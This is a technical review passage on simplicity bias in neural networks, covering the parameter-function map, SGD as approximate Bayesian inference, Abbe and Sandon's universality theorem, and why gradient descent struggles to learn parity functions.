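A coding argument explains why the likely outputs of a simple map must be simple. Anyone with a description of the map can work out the probability P(x) of every output x and give x a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. The description and the codeword together identify x, so its Kolmogorov complexity K(x) can't be much more than their combined length, which is short when the map is simple and x is likely. The argument is rigorous for true Kolmogorov complexity. Replacing K(x) with the compressed length of x is an approximation, and it fails for outputs such as the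 digits of π, which have a short program but look random to a compressor.

Together with Dingle's co-authors, Valle Pérez argues that neural networks meet the conditions. A short procedure can put the weights into the architecture and evaluate the network on every input. There are far more weight settings than functions, and the map from weights to functions is nonlinear. The condition they understand least is that the map should not mostly produce pseudorandom outputs.

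As Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, the bound doesn't show that a map is biased. A uniform distribution over all functions also satisfies it. The bound also allows a simple function to be very unlikely. For example, a threshold unit computes XOR with probability zero, which is consistent with the bound. Solomonoff's regret bound depends on the opposite kind of guarantee, a minimum weight for every computable hypothesis. Dingle and colleagues give a statistical result in that direction, showing that the probability of an output drawn at random is typically close to the upper bound on a logarithmic scale. This covers the outputs one is likely to see, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular simple function.

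Whether networks are biased therefore has to be tested by experiment. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 output bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them.

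For K̃ they used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. It cuts the string from left to right into pieces, each the shortest that has not occurred before, and counts them. It then averages this count with the count for the reversed string and multiplies by log₂ 128 = 7. A repetitive string needs few pieces. Every function that appeared often under random weights had low complexity on this measure, and changing the distribution of the weights had little effect.

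The researchers ranked the functions by frequency and found that the function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(88.7·r). The most common function had a probability of about 1.1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ under a uniform prior. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. But the researchers could observe at most ten of those orders, because their largest sample had ten billion draws.

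They also looked at real images, where there are too many possible functions to list. They used a theorem like Wilson's to convert the prior probability of the training labels into a bound on the error for new images. For 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, sorted into two classes, the bound for a network designed for images was 13.4%, and the trained network's error was 2.3%. A bound of 13.4% means that random weights would give all 10,000 correct labels with a probability of about e^(−1,400), compared with e^(−6,931) for coin tosses. As the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones, the prior probability fell by many orders of magnitude, so the untrained network favours labellings like the real one. The calculation treats the network as a Gaussian process, which it becomes when its layers are infinitely wide. The error bound also assumes that training selects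 among the functions that fit the data roughly as the prior would.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

The bias of a ReLU network hardly changes with the size of its initial weights, so it is difficult to tell whether the bias or some other property of the network is responsible for good generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, avoided this problem by using units that apply the tanh function, which maps any number smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. The bias of these networks depends strongly on the size of the initial weights.

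Mingard and colleagues drew each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√N, where N is the number of units in the layer. In tanh networks whose units have no added constant, σ = 1 separates two regimes. Below 1, in the ordered regime, a small difference between two inputs shrinks from layer to layer. Above 1, in the chaotic regime, the difference grows, and a deep enough network gives almost unrelated outputs for two nearly identical inputs. With σ = 2, a small difference can double at each layer and so grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. In their supplement, they prove that the prior over functions becomes uniform in the fully chaotic limit of infinite depth.

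Their main experiment again used seven binary inputs, with ten hidden layers of 40 units. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it got them all right, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples, and picking one of these uniformly at random does no better than chance on the rest. On simple targets, the σ = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 network. It usually learned a function somewhat simpler than the target, whereas the σ = 8 network learned more complex ones. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

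The σ = 8 network still has a large bias towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That bias isn't enough to make a simple function likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the total probability is the same at every level of complexity. For example, there are 1,024 times as many functions at K = 30 as at K = 20, but each is 1,024 times less likely. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.9K) instead, each further 100 bits of complexity raises the total probability at that level by a factor of 1,024, and almost all the probability goes to complex functions. The measured prior was nearly flat across levels of complexity with σ = 1 and concentrated at high complexity with σ = 8.

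A probability 10²⁵ times the average is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. By the regret bound for mixtures, an exact Bayesian with the σ = 8 prior could therefore lose up to 45 bits in learning one of the simplest functions. With the ReLU prior, which closely resembles the one for σ = 1, the loss for the most common function is at most 6 or 7 bits. In Solomonoff's framework, this difference would correspond to switching universal machines with a translator of about 38 bits. Such a difference would be negligible over a million predictions, but it is large for 64 binary labels, which carry at most 64 bits.

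Mingard and colleagues also discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. As they raised this limit past the target's complexity, the uniform learner's error grew steadily, while the σ = 1 network's error hardly changed because the network already favoured simple solutions.

Larger initial weights change where training starts and how it proceeds as well as the prior, so the prior might not explain the difference in results. To check this, the researchers multiplied the measured prior by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the training data. For both values of σ, the result was close to the distribution of complexities that training produced. The prior therefore seems to explain most of the difference here, but this does not show how far SGD preserves the prior in general.

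The same pattern appeared with images. On 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, fully connected tanh networks generalised worse as σ or the number of layers increased. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased network. These networks were too large to calculate the posterior directly, so the explanation relies on the similarity between these results and those from the small case.

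### Activation functions and untrained language models

A unit's activation function is the function it applies to its summed input. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared several activation functions in random networks with two continuous inputs. They evaluated each network on a grid to produce an image, then scored the image by the frequencies of the waves that sum to it, the order of the polynomials that sum to it, and how well it compresses with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm.

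ReLU networks nearly always produced smooth, low-frequency pictures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with both. Weight size affects the networks differently because doubling the weights and constants of a ReLU layer doubles its output without changing its shape, whereas doubling the input to a sine wave doubles its frequency. Width made no difference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed every kind of network towards low complexity, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity.

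Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies by fixing its first layer to a full set of waves and letting only their strengths and offsets vary. With random weights, the function it computes looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train the network, but it is practically useless for generalisation. They conclude that simplicity bias comes from particular components rather than neural networks in general. Researchers may have settled on these components because they suit the data people usually have.

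On some tasks, networks with a different preference work better. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several integers between 0 and 15 and classify the sum by its remainder on division by M. A smaller M makes the answer change faster as the inputs increase. ReLU networks generalised with M = 10, but with M = 7 or 4 they fitted the training data perfectly and failed on new cases. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions when the researchers scaled up the inputs to each activation by a suitable factor. The best factor was larger for the faster-changing tasks. In another experiment, each image showed a digit next to a band of colour, and both predicted the label. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, and reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate level of bias.

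Language models prefer simple sequences even before training. Goldblum and colleagues measured the complexity of a number sequence as the size of the shortest expression that generates it in a small language they defined. GPT-3, a trained language model, assigned exponentially higher probability to simpler sequences. Randomly initialised GPT models also preferred continuations that made the whole sequence simple.

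Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from an untrained GPT-2, drawing new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were relatively compressible. Replacing the standard activation function with ReLU made them more compressible, while tanh or sine made them less so. Some of the compressibility may come from always choosing the most probable next token, because a model whose probabilities barely change from step to step will then repeat itself. The differences between activation functions can't come from this alone, since tokens were chosen the same way for all of them.

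### Four meanings of "simple"

A function can be simple if a short program computes it, if flipping one input rarely changes its output (low sensitivity), if it contains only low frequencies, or if it has a short logical formula. For functions of seven binary inputs, the table gives sensitivity as the average number of single-bit flips that change the output, and formula length as the number of AND terms in the shortest formula that joins such terms with OR.

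| Function of seven inputs | Share of 1s | Flips that change the output | AND terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the last input | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1/2 | 2.2 | 35 |
| Parity (1 if the number of 1s is odd) | 1/2 | 7 | 64 |

Each of these four functions takes only a line or two of code, so a universal prior based on an ordinary programming language would give them all substantial weight. By the other measures, parity is as complex as a function of seven inputs can be. Flipping any bit of any input changes its output, it consists entirely of the highest frequency, and no function needs more AND terms. Its formula length, however, depends on which operations are allowed, since six XORs are enough to compute it.

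Random networks do not treat these four functions alike. Take a threshold unit with random weights, no added constant, and inputs of −1 and 1. The chance that it gives different outputs for two inputs is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two inputs that differ in one bit out of seven are 44 degrees apart, so the chance is about 25%, compared with 50% for a function chosen uniformly. With 100 bits it is about 6%. Parity gives different outputs for every pair of inputs that differ in one bit. The random unit favours giving similar inputs the same output, and the calculation does not involve program length. Mingard and colleagues cite work by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd that found the same low sensitivity to input changes in random networks with many layers.

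If a threshold unit has random weights, inputs of 0 and 1, and no added constant, then every possible number of 1s among its outputs, counted over all possible inputs, is provably equally likely. With two inputs, the number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4. With seven inputs, there are 128 possible numbers, each with probability 1/128. Only one function has no 1s, so it has the whole 1/128, while the many functions with 64 ones share the same probability between them. The theorem therefore shows a bias towards functions whose outputs are mostly 0s or mostly 1s, which happen to have short descriptions.

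Lopsidedness explains only part of the bias. Copying the last input gives the outputs 0101…, which are perfectly balanced but highly compressible, and random networks produce this function much more often than the average balanced function. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks only on perfectly balanced targets, the error still rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity and with sensitivity. They also found that networks generalised on some targets that had maximal Lempel-Ziv complexity but came from other random networks, so the bias must depend on some regularity that Lempel-Ziv complexity does not measure.

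The various complexity measures agree fairly well on the functions that random networks usually produce, so the experiments can't show which measure the prior follows. The pictures in *Neural Redshift* suggest that no single number fully describes the prior, because different activation functions left distinctive patterns that none of the three complexity scores captured.

### A bounded universal prior?

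Valle Pérez and colleagues raise the possibility that networks "intrinsically approximate universal induction", and say that the connection needs more theoretical work. Lucius Bushnaq sketches a possible proof in *Proof idea*. He conjectures that Bayesian learning with a uniform prior over the weights of a transformer or a recurrent network amounts to Solomonoff induction over programs of limited length, running time and memory.

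Counting the possible weight settings gives the intuition. Suppose that the weights take up 1,000 bits, of which 100 determine what the network does and the other 900 make no difference. Then 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings compute the same function, so its prior probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same probability that Solomonoff's prior gives to a 100-bit program.

Bushnaq divides the argument into six claims, none with a finished proof. The first adapts the standard bound on Solomonoff induction to predicting outputs from inputs, and he expects that someone has already proved it. He then argues that limits on program length, time and memory do little harm to prediction if some program within the limits predicts the data well enough, and that the choice of universal machine still makes a difference only as large as the length of a program that translates between machines. He thinks familiar methods will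 prove these claims. The fifth claim is that a transformer that repeatedly reads its own output acts as a bounded universal machine with its weights as the program. Partial proofs exist, but they use a simplified attention mechanism. The sixth claim is the conclusion, which he says would follow immediately from the others. He asks readers not to take the sketch too seriously yet.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth claim. Counting requires a program of ℓ bits to leave all but about ℓ bits of the weights free, which is harder to show than that some weights make a transformer run the program. Disabling an unused part of the network also fixes some bits, because setting a weight to zero specifies it as much as setting it to any other value. If a hidden unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, setting the outgoing weight to zero disables the unit and leaves the other 100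 free. Whether enough weights stay free for the number of fixed bits to be close to the program's length depends on the architecture.

Bushnaq also aims to connect universal induction to singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings compute the same function. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. The share of weight space taken up by good settings, those with a loss within ε of the best possible, shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a small λ means that good settings fill a large volume. Suppose there are two weights a and b, each between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.0001. If the excess loss is a² + b², the good settings form a disc that covers 0.008% of the square, and λ is 1. If the excess loss is (ab)², either weight can take any value when the other is zero, so the good settings form a cross that covers 5.6% of the square,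 and λ is 1/2.

A commenter on the post objects that λ and program length play different roles. With a countable list of hypotheses, the regret bound is a constant, and program length affects it only through the choice of prior. With continuous weights, the excess loss grows as λ·ln n, where n is the number of examples, and this term eventually exceeds any constant that program length contributes through the prior. Treating the weights as finite-precision numbers restores the countable case, but the commenter argues that this doesn't automatically create a link to Kolmogorov complexity either.

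The same commenter does accept a link in program synthesis, the search for a program that meets a specification. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) embedded the codes of Turing machines in a continuous space of noisy codes. Bits that a machine never uses are directions in which the code can vary freely, so the learning coefficient has an upper bound related to the length of the code. Choosing the shortest code for a function gives a bound in terms of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. This result applies to spaces built from programs, and extending it to the weights of ordinary networks would require further argument.

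For ordinary feed-forward networks, Bushnaq expects the natural measure of complexity to be closer to circuit complexity than to program length, because these networks have no loops and perform a fixed number of steps. Circuit complexity is the number of elementary operations in the smallest circuit that computes a function. A program can repeat an operation a thousand times with one line of code, but a circuit without loops has to include all thousand repetitions. A network with a fixed number of layers and units also cannot run some short programs at all, so their prior weight is zero.

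The experiments better fit the looser claim that common architectures strongly favour functions that are simple by several correlated measures. A universal prior over bounded programs must also guarantee a minimum weight to every short, fast program, and nobody has proved such a minimum for a standard network.

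## What gradient descent can and cannot learn

Random weights give a network a prior over functions, but training determines which function it learns. Exact Bayesian inference would keep every function that fits the data and weight each by its prior probability, whereas SGD follows one path through weight space and stops at one function. Researchers have idealised SGD in two ways, as sampling from the Bayesian posterior and as a computer that can run any efficient learning algorithm. Parity functions show the limits of both idealisations, because some algorithms learn them easily but ordinary training has great difficulty learning them.

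### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) studies SGD with a constant learning rate, which is the number that scales each step. The weights move towards a minimum of the loss and then keep bouncing around it, because each minibatch, or random sample of the data, gives a slightly different gradient. In the long run, the weights visit each region with a fixed frequency. The paper examines when these frequencies match a Bayesian posterior over the weights.

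The analysis rests on four assumptions:

- The noise in the gradient is Gaussian.
- The covariance of the noise is the same throughout the region that the weights visit.
- The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
- The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

For a single weight, let A be the curvature of the loss at its minimum, C the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, S the minibatch size, N the number of training examples and ε the learning rate. Minibatch gradient descent makes the weight fluctuate around the minimum with variance εC/(2SA), while the posterior has variance 1/(NA). The two variances are equal when ε = 2S/(NC), which is 0.005 if N = 10,000, S = 100 and C = 4.

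SGD uses one learning rate for all of a network's weights, and the best compromise depends on the average variance of their gradient noise. If two weights have independent gradient noise with variances of 1 and 9, the first ends up with a fifth of its correct posterior variance and the second with 1.8 times as much as it should have. Mandt and colleagues prove that SGD samples from the exact posterior if the steps are rescaled by the inverse of the noise's full covariance matrix, but for a network with a million weights, that matrix has a trillion entries.

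*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a similar condition. SGD would sample from the posterior if its noise had the right strength and was equally large in every direction and at every point. Its probability of landing in each minimum would then be proportional to the Bayesian evidence for that minimum, which favours broad minima over narrow ones.

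These conditions describe large networks poorly. Mandt and colleagues acknowledge that the early phase of training, when SGD is still moving toward a minimum, often violates their assumptions. That phase largely determines which minimum SGD reaches. Large networks also have directions in which the loss is flat, so the loss around a minimum is not bowl-shaped. And if a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, the gradient on each example is zero, so the noise that was supposed to drive the sampling disappears.

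SGD could still choose among functions much as a Bayesian would, even if it does not sample the weights correctly. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For each combination of network and dataset, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights. They stopped each one as soon as it classified every training example correctly, then recorded its predictions on a fixed test set. They treated networks with identical predictions as the same function, so the share of runs that produced a function estimates the probability that SGD finds it.

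The researchers compared this with the function's posterior probability under the network's prior. In principle, they could have sampled from this posterior by drawing random weights until a draw fit the data. That would have taken far too long, so they approximated the posterior with Gaussian processes.

The probability that training finds a given function was close to that function's posterior probability for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images, film reviews and radar measurements, and with several variants of SGD. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A tiny fraction of these functions, with low error and low complexity, accounted for most of the posterior probability and most of the training results. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the parameter-function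 map and not from SGD.

The optimiser has smaller effects. On MNIST, different variants of SGD produced slightly different distributions over functions. Changing the minibatch size also shifted the distribution, but changing the learning rate could compensate. Adding a layer to the architecture that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image raised the probability of the lowest-error function, both in training and in the Bayesian calculation. The prior also mattered more than the optimiser in the later experiments with tanh networks, where it accounted for most of the difference between trained solutions.

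However, the comparison covers only functions that recur in at most a million runs. The Gaussian process calculation is exact only for infinitely wide layers, and Mingard and colleagues cite work by Wenzel and colleagues that found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian networks of finite width. Mingard and colleagues also discarded every run that failed to fit the training data, so their experiment tests which functions SGD tends to find when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds. Random weights would fit 10,000 MNIST labels with a probability of about e^(−1,400), by the estimate described earlier, yet SGD fits them routinely. The sampling picture doesn't explain how SGD finds such rare weights or when it will fail to find them.

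### SGD as a universal learner

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that with suitable starting weights SGD can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can. If some algorithm learns a family of functions of n bits in polynomial time and from polynomially many examples, then one can construct, also in polynomial time, a network of polynomial size that reaches nearly the same accuracy when SGD trains it on one example at a time. The difference in accuracy vanishes as n grows. The starting weights may depend on the family, but not on which of its functions generates the data.

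The proof builds a computer out of a network. Part of the network performs calculations, using units whose activation function outputs 2 for any input above 1.5 and −2 for any input below −1.5. The function is flat in these ranges, so its derivative is zero and gradient descent does not change the incoming weights. The value 2 represents true and −2 represents false. A unit with two incoming weights of 1 and a constant of −2 then computes AND, because its total input is 2 when both inputs are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. These totals all lie in the flat ranges, so the weights stay fixed. Similar units compute OR and NOT, and these three gates are enough for any calculation.

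The rest of the network is memory. Each bit is the sign of a particular weight, and the calculating part controls when that weight can change. If the weight can change and the network's output is wrong, the gradient step multiplies the weight by −1. If the output is right, the gradient is zero and the memory doesn't change. The network therefore can't store anything from examples it gets right, which would be a problem for an algorithm that needs to learn from every kind of example. Abbe and Sandon solve this by making the network output random guesses at first. Each guess is wrong half of the time whatever the true label, so the network learns from a random half of the examples. It switches to real predictions once it has seen enough.

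The construction can include a bounded form of universal induction. The starting weights can encode a procedure that lists every program of at most log log n bits, trains them all on the same data, tests them on new data and keeps the most accurate. The list includes any given learning algorithm once n is large enough, but n has to reach 2¹⁰²⁴ before the list includes ten-bit programs. The basic construction also needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory components, although Abbe and Sandon note that a different activation function would reduce this to about a thousand.

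The starting weights in this theorem already contain the learning algorithm, and SGD only flips the stored bits. The theorem therefore does not show that SGD discovers good algorithms. It is useful to people who want to prove that SGD cannot learn something, because it shows that such a claim is true only if they restrict the starting weights, the precision or the minibatch size.

Ordinary training starts from independent random weights, which contain no gates, memory or stored program, so the theorem does not apply to it. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that such networks fail to learn a target function if its average squared correlation with the functions that random networks compute shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in n.

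### A hidden parity of 30 bits

Suppose each input has 30 random bits, and the label depends on a hidden subset of the positions. The label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to use labelled examples to find the right subset among 2³⁰, or about a billion, possibilities.

Let s₁, …, s₃₀ be unknown bits, with sᵢ = 1 if position i belongs to the subset. Each example gives a linear equation in which addition is modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. With only three positions, the inputs 110, 011 and 111 with the labels 1, 0 and 0 give the equations

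s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 1, and the first gives s₁ = 0. This method is Gaussian elimination, and with 30 unknowns it needs 30 independent equations. A random example is sometimes a combination of earlier ones, so the method needs 31.6 examples on average. With 40 examples, it succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The calculation takes tens of thousands of elementary steps.

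A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the subsets does equally well. The true subset determines every label, so the regret bound for mixtures limits the total loss to at most log₂ 2³⁰ = 30 bits. Solomonoff's prior adds only a constant number of bits to this bound, because a short program can compute a parity from the list of positions.

Neural networks do much worse at learning parities. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on random parities. The layer had ten times as many units as input bits, more than enough to express any parity. Learning slowed as they added bits, and at around 30 bits accuracy stayed at chance throughout training.

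Abbe and Sandon saw a different failure when they used SGD to train a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 pictures of a 13-by-13 grid. The squares were black or white at random, and each picture was labelled according to whether the number of black squares was even or odd. The network fitted all the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination would need about 180 pictures to identify the rule from all 2¹⁶⁹ possible parities.

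### Why the gradient reveals so little

A short calculation explains the first of these failures. If we write each input bit and each label as −1 or 1, with −1 for an odd count, a parity is the product of the bits in its subset. Multiplying two different parities gives the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two subsets. This product averages to zero over all inputs because it contains at least one random sign. Two different parities are therefore orthogonal. They agree on exactly half of the inputs, so knowing one does not help predict the other.

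Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the true parity and g(x) the derivative of the output with respect to one of the weights. The gradient of the squared error (p − h)²/2 for that weight, averaged over all inputs, is

E[p(x)·g(x)] − E[h(x)·g(x)].

Only the second term depends on the target. It measures the correlation between g and the hidden parity. Because the parities are orthogonal and have length 1, the squares of g's correlations with all 2³⁰ of them cannot add up to more than the average of g². The average over the possible targets is therefore at most

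E[g(x)²] / 2³⁰.

Adding up the weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The part of the gradient that distinguishes one parity from another has an average squared size of at most G²/2³⁰, where G² is the average squared length of the vector of derivatives. The bound holds for any differentiable network of any depth or width. A larger network can have a larger G, but G² would have to grow exponentially with n to match the growth of 2ⁿ.

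The square root of 2³⁰ is 32,768, so the typical signal is about 1/32,768 of G. Ordinary computer arithmetic can represent a difference this small, but the main obstacle at 30 bits is sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. In a minibatch of 1,000 examples, the noise is about a thousand times as large as the signal. It takes about a billion examples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, and with that many, a learner could almost have memorised the label of every possible input. With 100 bits, the signal is about 10⁻¹⁵ of G, and rounding errors become a serious problem too.

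In 1998 Michael Kearns studied learners that can query averages over the data but not individual examples. Each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Kearns proved that these statistical query learners cannot learn parities without exponentially many queries or an exponentially small τ. A gradient is an average over the data, so the same limit applies to gradient descent with approximate gradients.

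Suppose that G = 1 and τ = 0.01, and that the learner receives the average gradient over all parities whenever it is within τ of the true gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 10,000 parities have a gradient farther than τ from this average at any given step. All other targets produce the same next step, so eliminating half of the billion possibilities takes more than 50,000 steps. With 100 bits, it takes about 6 × 10²⁵. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) uses the same argument for gradients computed from a finite training set. With high probability, the gradients contain no information about the target during the allowed number of steps, and the trained network is the same for most parities.

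Gaussian elimination escapes this limit because it combines individual examples, but a few wrong labels can make it fail. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a set of 30 independent equations is free of errors only about 4% of the time, and nobody knows an efficient method for handling this noise when there are many bits. Label noise does not explain why gradient descent fails, however. Abbe and Sandon prove that it fails on parities when each step contains only an exponentially small amount of noise, which Gaussian elimination could round away if it were in the labels.

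Their more general result applies to any family of functions with labels that are balanced between the two classes. Let c be the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the family, and let m be the number of examples in each minibatch. If each step includes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the final accuracy is at most

1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + c)^(1/4),

where J is the total size of the gradient steps that the same network would take on random labels. For random parities c is 2⁻ⁿ. With large minibatches, polynomially many steps and noise that isn't too small, the second term vanishes as n grows. With m = 1 the bound usually allows perfect accuracy, which leaves room for the universality theorem.

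Minibatch size matters because the gradient on a single example can reveal that example's label, while an average over many examples mixes the labels together. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that if gradients have an error of up to τ, minibatches much larger than 1/τ² (10,000 for τ = 0.01) give a learner no more power than statistical queries. Smaller minibatches and higher precision avoid this limit.

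Small minibatches alone do not help an ordinary network, because random weights provide no way to add stored labels modulo 2. With a small learning rate, the steps on many single examples also add up to roughly one step along the average gradient. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD on single examples also fails to learn parities if the starting weights and the updates contain enough noise and small changes in the weights have limited effects on the loss.

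The difficulty extends beyond parities to targets that apply a periodic function, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of real-valued inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a result by Shamir showing that, for smoothly distributed inputs, the signal in the gradient is again exponentially small in both the number of inputs and the size of the target's weights.

### Parities that networks do learn

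If the hidden subset contains only three of the 30 positions, there are 4,060 possibilities instead of a billion. The bound on the squared signal is then G²/4,060, so a gradient can carry much more information about the target. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that many kinds of network learn such sparse parities. If n is the number of positions and k is the size of the subset, the number of steps is roughly n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the limit for statistical queries. Accuracy stays near chance for most of training and then rises abruptly.

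Barak and colleagues show that SGD makes steady progress that isn't visible in the loss, even though those curves suggest a random search. A single ReLU unit illustrates how. It has 31 inputs, each −1 or 1, all its weights start at 1, and the target is x₁x₂. The gradient for the weight on xᵢ depends on the average of x₁x₂xᵢ, where examples that leave the unit inactive count as zero. This average is 0.072 for each of the two relevant inputs and −0.0025 for each of the others, so the relevant weights move 29 times as far in the first step. Further steps widen the difference, although the output at first remains a poor predictor of the label.

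The network still needs far more data than a Bayesian. With 4,060 equally likely subsets, the Bayesian loses at most 12 bits. The network's prior favours sparse subsets less strongly, and gradient descent has to find the relevant positions through weak correlations.

The argument from 2³⁰ possible targets doesn't apply when the target is always the same parity, such as the parity of all 30 bits, because a statistical-query learner could output that function without looking at any data. Ordinary networks still have difficulty learning it, and researchers took longer to explain why.

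Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that networks can learn the full parity efficiently if every starting weight is randomly −1 or 1. A possible reason is that the weighted sum of the inputs then determines the parity. With four inputs and weights of 1, the sum is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when zero, one, two, three or four inputs are −1, and the parity alternates from each sum to the next. Other choices of sign at most reverse which parity goes with each sum. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights spreads out the sums, so they can overlap. Abbe and colleagues prove that learning still works if the noise is at most about 1/n in size, and fails if it is larger than a certain constant.

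Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a broader negative result for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. They show that a form of gradient descent with random perturbations learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a minimal size. Their proof relies on the weak correlation between a threshold unit's on-off pattern and large parities. Gradient descent therefore fails here on a single function with a very short program, which a universal prior would strongly favour. The architecture also matters, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits in sequence and keeps a running state, can learn the full parity.

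Some complex functions are learnable because their simpler parts have signals of their own. Consider a parity of ten positions out of 30. There are about 30 million such subsets, and a learner gets no credit for finding nine of the ten. Now suppose the target is the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

with the positions hidden from the learner. The first term correlates with a single input, so gradient descent can find it easily. Once the network represents x₁, the term x₁x₂ is only one multiplication away, and so on. A learner that finds one position at a time has at most 30 candidates for the first, 29 for the second and 21 for the tenth, or 255 in total. Gradient descent does not literally test the candidates one by one, but the comparison shows how much easier the search becomes.

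Abbe and Sandon think that much ordinary data has this kind of structure. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top-left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to compute something slightly correlated with the colour of that pixel, so training can start from that correlation. They offer this as an intuition and have not measured it.

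### Supervision of intermediate steps

When the data do not provide such steps, a teacher can add them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used small images of a straight line that sloped either up or down. Each training example consisted of k images, and its label was the parity of their slopes. One network scored each image separately, and a second network combined the scores. The researchers trained this system either on the final label alone or with each image's slope as an additional label.

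The first version got 20,000 training steps and the second only 2,500, but the second still did better. Its advantage grew quickly with k, until the first version made no visible progress. If each score has a correlation of 0.1 with the true slope early in training, the product of four independent scores has a correlation of only 0.0001 with the final label. The slope labels in the second version let the network that produces the scores learn directly from the correlation of 0.1.

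Extra labels can also help by reducing noise in the gradient. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagined a network that reads a news item and divides money among k stocks, only one of which the item affects. Training on the profit and training on the name of the affected stock give the same gradient on average. But the profit also depends on random movements in the other stocks, so at the start of training, the gradient noise has about k times the variance when training on the profit. With 500 stocks, training on the profit would require averaging about 500 times as many examples to get an equally reliable gradient.

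A language model can receive intermediate supervision through a chain of thought, which is text that the model writes and reads back before it answers. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* contrasts a positive result for this kind of training with a negative result for training on the final label alone. If every intermediate result is the product of two values already in the text, the first step has only 435 possible pairs of the 30 inputs. The bound on the squared signal is then G²/435 instead of G²/2³⁰. Someone or something must supply the correct intermediate results, so part of the search takes place before gradient descent begins.

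### The universal guarantee after training

Training preserves part of the preference for simple functions that Solomonoff's guarantee relies on, since SGD roughly followed the network's prior on the tasks that Mingard and colleagues studied. But that finding covers only particular networks and datasets, and no one has shown that the prior itself gives every short program at least some minimum probability.

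The bound on total loss does not hold for networks trained by gradient descent. A network that stays at chance on a hidden parity of 30 bits loses at least one bit per example on average. After a million new examples, its total loss is at least a million bits on average, compared with at most 30 for the uniform Bayesian. The loss of a learner that never improves eventually exceeds any constant that depends only on the length of the target's program. Solving this problem does not require the unlimited computing power of Solomonoff's ideal, because Gaussian elimination solves it almost instantly.

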